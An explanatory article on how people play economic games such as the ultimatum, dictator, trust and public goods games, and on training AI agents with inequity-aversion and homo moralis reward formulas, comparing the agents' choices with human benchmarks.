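# Training AI agents to be fair or prosocial, and whether they match human social preferences

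## Social dilemmas, economic games and how people play them

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Many agents learn which actions to choose by using a numerical score called reward. When several agents share an environment, each usually learns to raise its own reward, and the result can be bad for all of them. Researchers have therefore trained agents to take account of what others receive, for instance by subtracting a penalty when rewards are unequal or by rewarding an agent when others gain. Economists use the term social preference for a concern for other people's outcomes or intentions that affects one's own choices. They have spent decades measuring these preferences in people, mostly with simple games played for money. If an agent is trained to be fair, is it fair in the same way people are?

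Answers to that question often conflate three claims. The first is that training changed the agent's behaviour, which researchers can establish by comparing the agent before and after training. The second is that the behaviour resembles people's, which requires a human benchmark, meaning choices recorded from human participants in the same or a comparable experiment. The third is that people want a machine to behave this way, which requires asking them.

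In an early example, *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, de Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008) used a description of human fairness as a prescription for machines. They gave learning agents a formula that economists had used to describe human choices, reasoning that this would keep the agents aligned with human expectations. They also argued that a purely selfish bargaining program will lose deals because people turn down insulting offers. But this only shows that the program needs to predict what people will consider fair. A close match with human data does not establish whether its owner would also want it to refuse a bad deal at the owner's expense, as people often do.

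### The prisoner's dilemma

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does. The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest version. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and their choices fix what both earn:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 5 each | 1 for you, 6 for the other |
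| **You defect** | 6 for you, 1 for the other | 2 each |

Defecting earns one unit more whatever the other player does (6 instead of 5 if the other cooperates, 2 instead of 1 if the other defects). Two players who care only about their own money will therefore both defect and earn 2 each, though they would have earned 5 each by cooperating. In the usual notation, *T* is the temptation payoff (6), *R* the reward for mutual cooperation (5), *P* the payoff for mutual defection (2) and *S* the payoff for a lone cooperator (1). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. Many researchers also require 2*R* > *T* + *S*, so that mutual cooperation gives the largest joint total.

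Many people cooperate anyway, even with a stranger they will never meet again. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran three experiments with 1,993 participants. In one of them, students at Nottingham and online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each played eight versions of the game without learning the results in between. Depending on the version, 28% to 49% of the students and 40% to 60% of the online workers cooperated. A quarter of the students defected in all eight games, 8% cooperated in all eight, and the other 67% did some of each.

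They switched partly because of the money. The size of the payoffs doesn't matter to a purely selfish player as long as their order stays the same. But cooperation among the students fell from 49% to 38% when the payoff for mutual defection doubled from 200 to 400 points, with the temptation to defect and the relative risk of cooperating alone held constant. Across all their experiments, Gächter and colleagues found that people cooperated more when the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection was larger. A larger temptation to defect also reduced cooperation, but the effect was clear only when the same people played several versions of the game.

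Studies do not fully agree on which payoffs matter. In *Risk and Temptation*, a meta-study of 96 prisoner's dilemma studies, Mengel (2018) found that the risk of cooperating alone best explained the differences between one-shot games. Gächter and colleagues reanalysed the one-shot and randomly matched games in that dataset. When they kept only the games that met both conditions above, the effect of risk was no longer significant, although this left just 36 of the 73 games. Either way, payoff sensitivity (how far choices change when the stakes change) belongs in any comparison with people. An agent that cooperated half the time in every version of the game would look roughly human in several of them, even though it ignored the payoffs that influence human players.

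### Dividing money: the ultimatum and dictator games

In the ultimatum game, a proposer receives, say, $10 and offers some of it to a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any offer above zero, so a selfish proposer who foresees this offers the smallest amount possible.

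In practice, proposers in the ultimatum game offer a substantial share of the money, and responders often reject low offers. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40.4% of the money on average and responders rejected 16.2% of offers. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues report in *‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective* that among students, the most common offer is an even split, and responders reject offers of 20% about half the time. In Oosterbeek and colleagues' data, as the stakes rose from a trivial sum to more than a sixth of a country's yearly income per head, the share offered fell by less than six percentage points, though rejections became rarer.

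The 40% figure has become a standard target for artificial agents. It is based on 75 results, of which 28 came from the United States and nearly two thirds had mainly economics or business students as participants. The analysis used only the average offer from each result, because most papers did not report how widely the offers varied. Oosterbeek and colleagues themselves call averages a crude summary of ultimatum game data.

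A high offer is also ambiguous, because the proposer may care about fairness or may just fear rejection. The dictator game removes that fear. One player divides the $10 and the other has no say, so a selfish dictator keeps everything. The difference between the two games gives a rough estimate of how much generosity is strategic. Henrich and colleagues ran both games in three small-scale societies, the Orma, the Hadza and the Tsimane, where average dictator gifts were 70%, 60% and 86% of average ultimatum offers. Fear of rejection may therefore explain some of the generosity in the ultimatum game, but people gave a good deal without it.

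The usual benchmark for giving in dictator games is Engel's (2011) meta-analysis, *Dictator games*, which found an average gift of about 28% of the money. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' choices with this figure and found that Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, for example, almost always split the money evenly. An even split differs from the average human choice, but people may well prefer it in a machine that handles money on their behalf.

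The 28% figure also depends on the rules of the game. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) reanalyzed Engel's data and found the results robust, except that people give less when they can also take money from the other player. The most common choice varies as well. Student dictators most often give nothing, but the most common gift was half in *The effects of exposure to images of others' suffering and vulnerability*, an experiment whose subject may have encouraged generosity.

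### The trust game

In a trust game, one player sends money to another and risks getting nothing back. In the version that *Aging and wisdom* describes, an investor and a trustee each start with $10. The investor may send some of it to the trustee, and the experimenter triples the amount sent. The trustee then decides how much to return. If the investor sends $5, the trustee receives $15, and if the trustee returns $7, the investor ends with $12 and the trustee with $18. A selfish trustee would return nothing. A selfish investor would expect this and send nothing, so both would end with $10.

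*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) collected 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. On average, investors sent half of their money and trustees returned 37% of what they had available. When the experimenter triples the money sent, investors break even if trustees return one third, so trusting the average person is only slightly profitable. The amount sent also depended on whether the other player was simulated, so results from games between people may be the wrong benchmark for games between people and machines.

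*The determinants of trust* reports on representative samples from Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and the United States. Investors sent an average of 6 units out of 10, but 40% sent exactly 5, 28% sent all 10, and 5% sent nothing. An agent that always sent 6 would match the human average but not the choice made by either of the two largest groups. Agents therefore have to be compared with the distribution of human choices, because comparing averages can easily mislead.

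### Public goods and punishment

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. In the version that Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whoever contributed it. If player *i* contributes *g*ᵢ, that player earns

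*πᵢ* = 20 − *gᵢ* + 0.4 × (total contributions of the group).

A player who contributes a token gives up 1 and gets back only 0.4, so selfish players contribute nothing. But the group as a whole receives 1.6 from each contributed token. Each player earns 32 if everyone contributes everything and 20 if nobody contributes. A single free rider among three full contributors earns 44, while the others earn 24.

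In real groups, contributions start fairly high and then fall. Across 12 earlier experiments that Fehr and Gächter cite, average contributions in the early rounds were between 40% and 60% of the endowment, but in the final round 73% of the 1,042 participants gave nothing. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) attributes the decline to imperfect conditional cooperation: many people are willing to contribute if others do, but want to contribute somewhat less than the others. If everybody aims a little below the previous round's average, the average keeps falling even though nobody has become more selfish.

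Fehr and Gächter then added a second stage, in which players saw each other's contributions and could pay to punish. Each punishment point took a tenth off the target's earnings for that round and cost the punisher tokens, from 1 token for a single point up to 30 for ten. Selfish players would never spend money on this, and so the option should make no difference. It made a very large one. The table gives average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in the tenth and last round:

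| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| New group every round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | 3.2 | 18.2 |

The same participants played under both sets of rules, so differences between people cannot explain the gap. Contributions jumped as soon as the experimenters introduced punishment and dropped as soon as they removed it. In the groups that stayed together, 82.5% of players contributed everything in the last round with punishment, while 53% of the same players contributed nothing in the last round without it. Players gave the heaviest punishments to those whose contributions were furthest below the rest of the group's.

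A "human level" of cooperation is hard to define because the same people can contribute half, almost nothing or almost everything, depending on the round and the rules. A researcher who compares an agent with the human average therefore has to say which round and rules the average comes from. A match in the first round is weak evidence of a match in the tenth.

### Variation across societies

Most of these benchmarks describe how students play. To test whether they hold elsewhere, Henrich and colleagues ran the games in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers, with stakes worth at least a day's wages. Average ultimatum offers ranged from about a quarter of the money, among the Quichua and the Machiguenga of South America, to more than half among the Lamalera of Indonesia. Behavior did not fully match the selfish prediction in any of the societies.

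Responders varied even more. The Tsimane accepted all 70 offers, although nearly half were for 30% or less. The Hadza, who are foragers, rejected 24% of all offers and 43% of offers of 20% or less. Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, responders rejected offers above half about as often as offers below half. Neither selfishness nor a simple dislike of getting less than the other player would predict this.

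In the public goods game, both the average contribution and the distribution of contributions differed between groups. University of Michigan students gave 43% of their money on average, but a third gave nothing and about a quarter gave everything. The Machiguenga, who played under the same protocol with the same experimenters, gave 22% on average, and none gave everything. The Tsimane, who played a slightly different version, gave 54% on average, and hardly any of them gave nothing or everything.

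Henrich and colleagues found that societies whose members trade more in markets, or depend more on cooperation outside the household, tended to be more generous in the games. Age, sex and wealth did not consistently predict individual behavior. The figures for single societies deserve more caution than the overall spread, since a few rest on only 10 or 15 pairs of players and the instructions differed somewhat between sites. In the mostly student samples of Oosterbeek and colleagues, by contrast, rejections differed between regions of the world but offers did not. They also note that studies usually sample one city per country. One such study found higher offers in the United States than in Japan, and another found the opposite.

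Anyone who claims that an agent "plays like a human" therefore needs to specify which humans, because an agent that plays like Pittsburgh students can play differently from the Machiguenga.

### How machines learn to play

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes something, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable parameters. Training changes those parameters so that actions that led to more reward over time become more likely.

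The extrinsic reward is the reward that the game itself gives, such as the tokens in the public goods game. A designer can add an intrinsic reward, such as a penalty that grows with the gap between the agent's tokens and everyone else's, and the agent then learns to maximise the sum of the two. The best-known penalty of this kind comes from the economics of inequity aversion, the dislike of unequal outcomes. The arithmetic is the same as for human players. Contributing a token lowers the agent's extrinsic reward by 0.6, so contributing becomes the better choice only if it improves the intrinsic reward by more than 0.6 per token. The penalty changes which actions the training reinforces, and the agent need not dislike inequality in the way a person does.

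Training is harder when several agents learn at once, because each agent is part of the others' environment. A policy of contributing may earn a high reward in a group of contributors but a low one a thousand rounds later, when the others have learned to free-ride. The outcome depends on which agents trained together and for how long, so two agents with the same reward formula can end up behaving differently. Many experiments also use sequential social dilemmas, which unfold over many steps. For example, agents might harvest from a shared orchard that regrows only if they leave some fruit on the trees. They have to discover a whole course of restrained action, because no single action counts as "cooperate". Human participants in a one-shot game, by contrast, read the instructions and choose once.

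A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and it writes replies by predicting repeatedly. Fine-tuning trains the model further to change how it behaves, either on examples of good replies or by reinforcement learning with a reward for each reply. To have the model play an ultimatum game, an experimenter describes the game in words and reads the offer from the reply. The model's policy is how likely it is to give each possible reply to a given description, and changing the wording can change those likelihoods.

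That creates two difficulties for comparisons with people. Language models learn from text that includes textbooks and papers about these very games, so a model may make a humanlike offer partly because it has learned about the experiments. And when a researcher asks one model the same question a hundred times, its answers vary by chance, whereas the answers of a hundred people vary largely because of lasting differences between them, such as those between the students who defected in all eight prisoner's dilemmas and the few who always cooperated. Even if the two distributions were identical, they could predict different behaviour in the next game.

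## Writing a fairness preference as a formula

De Jong and colleagues took their description of human fairness from Fehr and Schmidt's *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). People look fair in the ultimatum game and in public goods games with punishment, but they look selfish in public goods games without punishment and in competitive markets, where they let one side take nearly everything. Fehr and Schmidt asked whether a single preference, which some people have and others lack, could explain all of these results.

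They wrote the preference as a utility function, a formula that gives each outcome a score. The player picks the action that leads to the highest score. For player *i* and one other player *j*, with payoffs *xᵢ* and *xⱼ*, the score is

*Uᵢ* = *xᵢ* − α × max(*xⱼ* − *xᵢ*, 0) − β × max(*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*, 0).

The first term is the player's own money. The second subtracts α for every unit by which the player is behind, and the third subtracts β for every unit by which the player is ahead. The "max" sets a penalty to zero when it does not apply, and an equal outcome has no penalty. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.3, getting 40 while the other player gets 60 is worth 40 − 0.6 × 20 = 28. Getting 60 while the other gets 40 is worth 60 − 0.3 × 20 = 54. A selfish player has α = β = 0.

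Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is no larger than α, because people seem to mind being behind more than being ahead. They also kept β between 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, a player who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player, since the gift costs one dollar but narrows the gap by two. At β = 1, the player would be willing to throw away a dollar just to reduce the lead, which Fehr and Schmidt considered very implausible. They believed some people enjoy being ahead and so have a negative β, but left them out because they hardly affect the outcome of the games they studied. α has no upper limit. A player with α = 4 will give up a dollar if this costs a richer opponent at least $1.25.

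With *n* players, the formula compares player *i* with each of the others and averages the penalties:

*Uᵢ* = *xᵢ* − α/(*n* − 1) × Σ max(*xⱼ* − *xᵢ*, 0) − β/(*n* − 1) × Σ max(*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*, 0).

Each sum compares the player with each of the other players, so inequality among those others does not matter in itself. A player who has 10 is equally satisfied whether the other two have 0 and 8 or 4 each, because the player's total lead over them is 12 either way. A designer who wants an agent to care about the distribution among the others needs a different formula.

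If α is negative and equal to −β, the two-player formula becomes (1 − β)*xᵢ* + β*xⱼ*. This is plain altruism, where the player puts some weight on the other's payoff no matter who is ahead. Social Value Orientation expresses the same kind of balance as an angle. Games with many steps need a further change because agents rarely receive their rewards at the same moment.

### The ultimatum game, step by step

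Suppose that a proposer and a responder divide 100 units, and the responder has α = 0.6. The proposer offers 20 and keeps 80. The responder would be 60 behind, so accepting is worth

20 − 0.6 × 60 = −16.

Rejecting leaves both players with nothing, which is worth 0. The responder therefore rejects, although this means giving up 20 units.

For any offer *s* below 50, the responder would be behind by 100 − 2*s*. Accepting is at least as good as rejecting when

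*s* − α(100 − 2*s*) ≥ 0, or *s* ≥ 100 × α/(1 + 2α).

With α = 0.6 the threshold is 60/2.2, or about 27 units. As α increases, the threshold rises quickly at first and then levels off, from 20 at α = 1/3 to 30 at α = 0.75 and 44 at α = 4, without ever reaching 50. The responder also accepts every offer above half, because rejecting one removes the inequality only by destroying the whole sum, which is not worthwhile for any β below 1. The formula therefore cannot reproduce the behaviour of the Au and the Gnau, who sometimes rejected offers above half.

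The proposer keeps 100 − *s* and is ahead by 100 − 2*s*, so an accepted offer is worth

100 − *s* − β(100 − 2*s*).

Raising the offer by one unit costs the proposer 1 and reduces the penalty by 2β. If β is above 0.5, the penalty falls by more than 1, so the proposer keeps raising the offer until it reaches half. Beyond half, the proposer would lose money and also end up with less than the other player. With β = 0.7, an even split is worth 50 to the proposer, while offering 27 is worth about 41.

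If β is below 0.5, the proposer wants to keep as much as possible and offers the least the responder will accept. A proposer with β = 0.3 who knows the responder's α therefore makes the same offer as a selfish one.

Real proposers do not know whom they are facing. Fehr and Schmidt therefore assumed a mixed population, which they chose to fit the ultimatum game data:

| α | Share of people | Smallest offer they accept |
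|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | anything |
| 0.5 | 30% | 25% |
| 1 | 30% | 33% |
| 4 | 10% | 44% |

Self-interest alone leads to fairly generous offers, because a selfish proposer who meets a random member of this population does best by offering a third of the 100. Nine in ten responders accept that offer, so the proposer earns 60 on average. Offering 25 would earn 45, because only 60% of responders accept, and offering 44 would earn about 56.

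Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30% of people have a β of 0, 30% have 0.25 and 40% have 0.6. These three groups would offer 33%, 44% and 50%. The average is 43%, close to the 40% that people offer in experiments. But under the same assumptions, responders would reject only about 3% of offers, because only the α = 4 group would reject any, and only when offered a third. Responders rejected 16% of offers in the experiments that Oosterbeek and colleagues collected.

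### The same weights in other games

In the public goods game from the previous section, each token in the common project pays 0.4 to every player. Contributing a token costs the contributor a net 0.6 and reduces their lead over each other player by one token. A player who is ahead will therefore contribute only if β is above 0.6. In general, the payment per token and β must add up to more than 1.

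Fehr and Schmidt considered a typical version with four players and a payment of 0.5, where contributing requires a β above 0.5. They assumed that 40% of people have a β that high, so the chance that all four members of a group do is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%. One free rider is enough to end cooperation, because the others dislike being behind and stop contributing too.

When players can punish each other, a high α helps sustain cooperation rather than undermining it. Contributors who strongly dislike being behind will pay to lower a free rider's earnings, and selfish players contribute because they expect this. Fehr and Schmidt calculated that 61% of randomly drawn groups would meet their conditions for full cooperation with punishment. In the experiments, about 80% of players cooperated fully. The calculation shows only that full cooperation is possible in such groups, since contributing nothing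 can also be a stable outcome.

In competitive markets, the weights can have no effect on the outcome. Fehr and Schmidt analysed a game in which several proposers make offers to a single responder, who may take the highest one. Every proposer who is about to lose wants to bid slightly more, because the outcome will be unequal either way and they would rather win. The responder ends up with everything, whatever α and β the players have. In an experiment with nine proposers, play reached this result within about five or six rounds in each of four countries. A group of agents can therefore look completely selfish in one environment even if most of them have large fairness weights.

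### An early test with learning agents

De Jong and colleagues used the formula as the reward for agents called continuous action learning automata, which choose a number, in this case how much of the 100 units to demand. Each agent keeps a bell-shaped distribution of possible demands. In each round it evaluates two demands, the distribution's mean and a random draw. The mean moves towards the draw if the draw scores higher, and away from it if the draw scores lower. The spread of the distribution also adjusts, so that the agent explores less as it settles on a demand.

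Nearly all the experiments used α = 0.6 and β = 0.3 for every agent. The agents began with an equal split and played 10,000 rounds. De Jong and colleagues repeated most experiments 1,000 times. In the two-player ultimatum game, only the proposer learned, while the responder followed a fixed rule of rejecting any offer that gave it a negative score.

The proposer learned to keep 72.3 units and offer 27.7 on average, almost exactly the 72.7 and 27.3 that the formula predicts. When de Jong and colleagues removed the responder's right to reject and left β at 0.3, the proposer kept everything, so it had offered the 27.7 units only because of the threat of rejection, not because of its own dislike of being ahead. When they raised β to 0.7, the proposer offered half even without that threat.

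They then extended the ultimatum game to larger groups. The agents take shares in turn, and the last agent gets what remains and may reject the whole division. They also tested the Nash bargaining game, in which all agents state their demands at the same time and everyone gets nothing if the demands total more than 100. Any agent could also reject the result as unfair. With *n* agents, the smallest share an agent will accept is α/(α*n* + *n* − 1) of the total.

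| Game | Agents | Smallest acceptable share | Average shares learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | 3 | 15.8 | 41, 41, 18 |
| Ultimatum | 4 | 11.1 | 29, 29, 29, 13 |
| Ultimatum | 10 | 4.0 | about 10.5 each, 6.7 for the last |
| Nash bargaining | 2 | 27.3 | 48.2 each |
| Nash bargaining | 3 | 15.8 | about 33 each |
| Nash bargaining | 10 | 4.0 | 9.8 each |

Most of these results required changes to the learning rule. An agent's score rises as it demands more, then suddenly drops to zero when another agent rejects the demand. With the standard rule, two agents in the Nash bargaining game never kept a valid agreement for a full run. De Jong and colleagues limited the size of each adjustment and made agents lower their demands when both demands they tried earned nothing. After that, every run with two agents succeeded.

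Some of the equality in the table comes from the agents learning simultaneously rather than from the fairness penalty. In the three-player ultimatum game, the first agent could have taken about 64 units without causing a rejection. It ended with 41 because the second agent was also raising its demand, and the last agent's threshold limited them both. De Jong and colleagues considered this outcome more human, since most people do not exploit the others either. With 100 agents, the last one received about twice as much as the others, because the other 99 could only approximate their best demands.

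The agents learned what the formula prescribes. De Jong and colleagues concluded that the agents' behaviour was also compatible with human fairness, because the formula describes people well. With these weights, however, it does not describe the average person well. The agents offered about 28%, while the same paper cites a human average of about 40%.

Part of the gap arises because the learning proposer faced the same responder for 10,000 rounds and could find that responder's exact threshold. In the mixed population that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, 40% of responders would reject an offer of 27.7, so the agent would earn about 43 units on average instead of the 60 it could earn by offering a third. De Jong and Tuyls later noted more generally, in *Human-inspired computational fairness* (2011), that the best offer depends completely on the responder's threshold, which the proposer may not know.

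### Homo moralis: what if everyone did this?

A player with Fehr-Schmidt preferences judges an action by the payoffs it is likely to produce. Homo moralis, a model from the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, also judges it by what would happen if everyone acted in the same way. Let π(*x*, *y*) be the player's own payoff from strategy *x* when the other player uses strategy *y*. The utility is

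*U*(*x*, *y*) = (1 − κ) × π(*x*, *y*) + κ × π(*x*, *x*).

The first part is the payoff the player expects. The second is the payoff the player would get if the other player used the same strategy. The weight κ on the second part runs from 0, for a selfish player, to 1, for a player who considers only the hypothetical case.

Take the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, where mutual cooperation pays 5 each, mutual defection pays 2 each, and a lone defector gets 6 while the lone cooperator gets 1. If the other player is going to cooperate, the two choices are worth

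- cooperate: (1 − κ) × 5 + κ × 5 = 5
- defect: (1 − κ) × 6 + κ × 2 = 6 − 4κ.

Cooperating is better when κ is above 0.25. If the other player defects, cooperating is worth 1 + 4κ and defecting is worth 2, so the threshold is again 0.25. With these payoffs, a homo moralis player with κ = 0.3 cooperates whatever the other player does.

An inequity-averse player, by contrast, cooperates only with someone who is likely to cooperate too. If the other player cooperates, defecting is worth 6 − 5β and cooperating is worth 5, so a player with β above 0.2 cooperates. If the other player defects, cooperating is worth 1 − 5α, which is always less than the 2 from defecting.

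Because both kinds of player often make the same choice, an experiment needs careful design to tell them apart. *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (van Leeuwen and Alger, 2023) gives the example of a trust game in which both players get 30 if the investor does not invest. If the investor does invest, the trustee can either keep most of the money, leaving 10 for the investor and 90 for the trustee, or share it equally. If the investor is selfish or inequity-averse and expects the trustee to keep most of the money, it doesn't matter whether sharing would have paid 50 each or 70 each, because the investor expects 10 either way. It does matter to a homo moralis investor who would share as a trustee, because it changes what would happen if both players acted the same way. A large enough κ can make this investor switch to investing when the shared payoff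 rises from 50 to 70.

### Estimating the weights in people

Van Leeuwen and Alger combined the two models. Their main formula subtracts the α and β penalties from the homo moralis utility. They had 136 participants at Tilburg University play 18 games: six sequential prisoner's dilemmas, six trust games and six ultimatum games. Participants decided what they would do in both roles and reported what they expected others to do. These expectations matter because a person who defects may be selfish, or may just expect the other player to defect.

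In the statistical model, people choose higher-scoring strategies more often but sometimes choose lower-scoring ones. The main analysis covers 112 participants. Van Leeuwen and Alger left out the other 24 because each had at least one estimated weight above 2 or below −2, which suggested that the formula did not explain their choices.

| | α (being behind) | β (being ahead) | κ (homo moralis) |
|---|---|---|---|
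| Everyone treated as one type | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Two types: the larger (62%) | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Two types: the smaller (38%) | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| One type, with risk aversion | 0.13 | −0.01 | 0.20 |

These weights are smaller than the ones de Jong and colleagues used for α. In the first row, β is larger than α, although Fehr and Schmidt assumed the opposite. By itself, an α of 0.16 would give an ultimatum threshold of only 12%, compared with 27% for an α of 0.6.

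A κ of 0.10 is also too small to produce cooperation on its own in the prisoner's dilemma above. With all three weights from the first row, a player would cooperate only if they thought the other player was at least 70% likely to cooperate. That makes the average participant a conditional cooperator, like many players in the public goods game.

Individual estimates of β varied widely, from −1.55 to 1.08, so some participants liked being ahead. The model with two types of participant fitted the data much better than the model with one, and neither type was purely selfish.

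The last row shows how much the estimates depend on assumptions about risk. The estimates in the first three rows are based on the assumption that people value a gamble at its average payoff. When van Leeuwen and Alger instead assumed a common form of risk aversion, β fell to about zero, κ doubled, and the model fitted better. Risk aversion, like a preference for equality, favours an even split in the ultimatum game, and a formula that leaves it out attributes its effect to β. An engineer who copies β = 0.24 into an agent could therefore be mistaking people's risk aversion for a preference for equality.

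Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, later used homo moralis as a training target for a language model.

### Does inequity aversion describe people?

The Fehr-Schmidt formula does poorly at predicting behavior in the dictator game. It predicts that a dictator with β above 0.5 will give half and one with β below 0.5 will give nothing, but in one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt discuss, about 60% of dictators gave something in between. They replied that the linear penalty is only a simplification. If each additional unit of lead hurts more than the one before, the formula can predict amounts between nothing and half, and the main results for the other games still hold, though the formula loses some of its appealing simplicity.

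A deeper problem is that people also care about the size of the total and about whoever has least. Suppose you can leave yourself and a stranger with $10 each, or raise the stranger's payoff to $18 at no cost to yourself. The formula predicts that anyone with a positive α will refuse to raise it. *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (Charness and Rabin, 2002) found that people were more concerned with raising payoffs, especially for those who had least, than with reducing differences. *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments* (Engelmann and Strobel, 2004) reached a similar conclusion. In its experiments, the Fehr-Schmidt formula did better than a rival theory of inequity aversion, but apparently because it often favoured the choice that helped the worst-off player.

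Fehr, Michael Naef and Schmidt replied in 2006 that the result depended on who took part, because economics students value a larger total more than other people do. That limits how far the finding generalises, but it does not fix the formula, which still counts a free gift to someone else as a loss. Refusing to give such gifts would usually be a defect in an agent that works on people's behalf, even if some people refuse too.

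The formula also leaves out intentions. Fehr and Schmidt describe an experiment by Sally Blount in which responders received ultimatum offers either from the proposer or from a random device. Some responders rejected unequal offers in both cases, but responders demanded significantly more when the proposer had chosen the offer. A fixed α cannot explain the difference, because the payoffs were the same.

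Fehr and Schmidt answered that α and β may stand in for a concern with intentions. People usually infer a bad intention from an unequal offer, so someone who wants to punish bad intentions will behave like someone who dislikes being behind. On this view, the weights should stay constant only across games where the other player acts deliberately. An α estimated from games between people may therefore be wrong for offers that people believe a machine made.

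Attempts to add intentions to the formula have had mixed results. Van Leeuwen and Alger included terms that change α after an unkind move and β after a kind one. These terms improved the fit and hardly affected κ. But for one group of participants the terms had the wrong sign, implying that these participants minded being behind less when the other player had behaved badly.

In *Experimental economics: Where next?* (2010), Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked argued that Fehr and Schmidt had too much freedom in choosing the weights when they tested their theory, so its agreement with several games was weak evidence. The choice of β = 0.6 is an example. In the ultimatum game, every β above 0.5 leads to an even split, so ultimatum data fit 0.55 as well as 0.6. But in the public goods game with a payment of 0.4 per token, the players who enforce cooperation need a β of at least 0.6. If the fairest 40%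 of people had a β of 0.55 instead, the ultimatum predictions would stay the same, but the share of groups that meet the conditions for full cooperation with punishment would fall from 61% to zero.

Fehr and Schmidt rejected the criticism in a reply the same year. In their original paper, they had already called their comparison across games "rather crude" and suggested a stricter test, which was to measure each person's α and β in one experiment and see whether they predict what that person does in others.

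Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, ran such a test with 72 participants, none of whom were economists. Everyone played four games once and learned the results only at the end. The smallest offer a participant accepted in an ultimatum game gave α. A modified dictator game gave β. Participants could either keep £20 and leave the other player nothing, or give both players an equal amount, which ranged from £0 to £20 each. Someone indifferent between the unequal split and £12 each, for instance, has 20 − 20β = 12, so β = 0.4. Blanco and colleagues analysed the 61 participants whose answers gave a single value for each weight.

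The model did fairly well for the group as a whole. The average ultimatum offer was 40%, as in other studies. In the dictator game, 43% of participants preferred equal payoffs even when each player got £9 or less, which implies a β of at least 0.55. This share is close to the 40% that Fehr and Schmidt had assumed to have a high β.

The same weights were little help in predicting what each person would do in the other two games, a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. In the public goods game, every pound contributed paid £0.70 to each of two players, so the model predicted that only people with a β above 0.3 would contribute. Blanco and colleagues suggest that the model captures different motives in different games, and that a person who has one of these motives strongly need not have the others.

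The formula can therefore describe a population reasonably well but predict any one member's behavior poorly. An engineer who measures an owner's α in an ultimatum game and puts it into an agent's formula cannot expect the agent to contribute to a public good as the owner would.

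## Reinforcement learners that dislike unequal rewards

Fehr and Schmidt's formula compares payoffs that everyone receives at the same moment, as players do in an ultimatum game. Agents in a longer game usually receive rewards at different times. Suppose one agent ate ten apples a little while ago and another eats its first apple now. Their rewards at this step are 0 and 1, so the formula treats the agent that ate ten apples as the poorer one. A designer could instead compare total rewards at the end of the game, but the penalty would then arrive hundreds of steps after the actions that caused the inequality, and the learning algorithm would have to determine which earlier actions to discourage.

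Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, solved this by keeping a running sum of each agent's rewards in which older rewards count less. They could then use the formula to train agents that move around a map, gather food and fine each other.

### Comparing rewards over time

At each step *t*, agent *j*'s running sum becomes

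*eⱼ*(*t*) = γλ × *eⱼ*(*t* − 1) + *rⱼ*(*t*),

where *rⱼ*(*t*) is the extrinsic reward at that step. The discount factor γ sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one, and λ is a second setting that controls the fading. Their product is below 1, so old rewards count for less and less. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, multiplied the sum by 0.975 at each step, which means that a reward lost half its weight after about 27 steps.

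Each agent then learns from its own reward minus the two Fehr-Schmidt penalties, with running sums in place of payoffs:

*uᵢ*(*t*) = *rᵢ*(*t*) − α/(*n* − 1) × Σ max(*eⱼ*(*t*) − *eᵢ*(*t*), 0) − β/(*n* − 1) × Σ max(*eᵢ*(*t*) − *eⱼ*(*t*), 0).

(The equation printed in Hughes and colleagues' paper mixes up some of the indices. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, restate it in the form above.)

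In this example, three agents have α = 0.1, β = 0.05 and γλ = 0.9. Agent A has eaten a lot recently, B has eaten a little, and C has been cleaning a river and has eaten nothing. At the current step, only B eats an apple.

| Agent | Sum before | Reward now | Sum now | Penalty for being behind | Penalty for being ahead | What the agent learns from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 7.2 | 0 | 0.29 | −0.29 |
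| B | 2 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |

For example, A is 4.4 ahead of B and 7.2 ahead of C, so its penalty is 0.05/2 × 11.6 = 0.29. The original formula would have given both A and C −0.05 at this step for being one apple behind B, even though A had eaten the most and C had eaten none.

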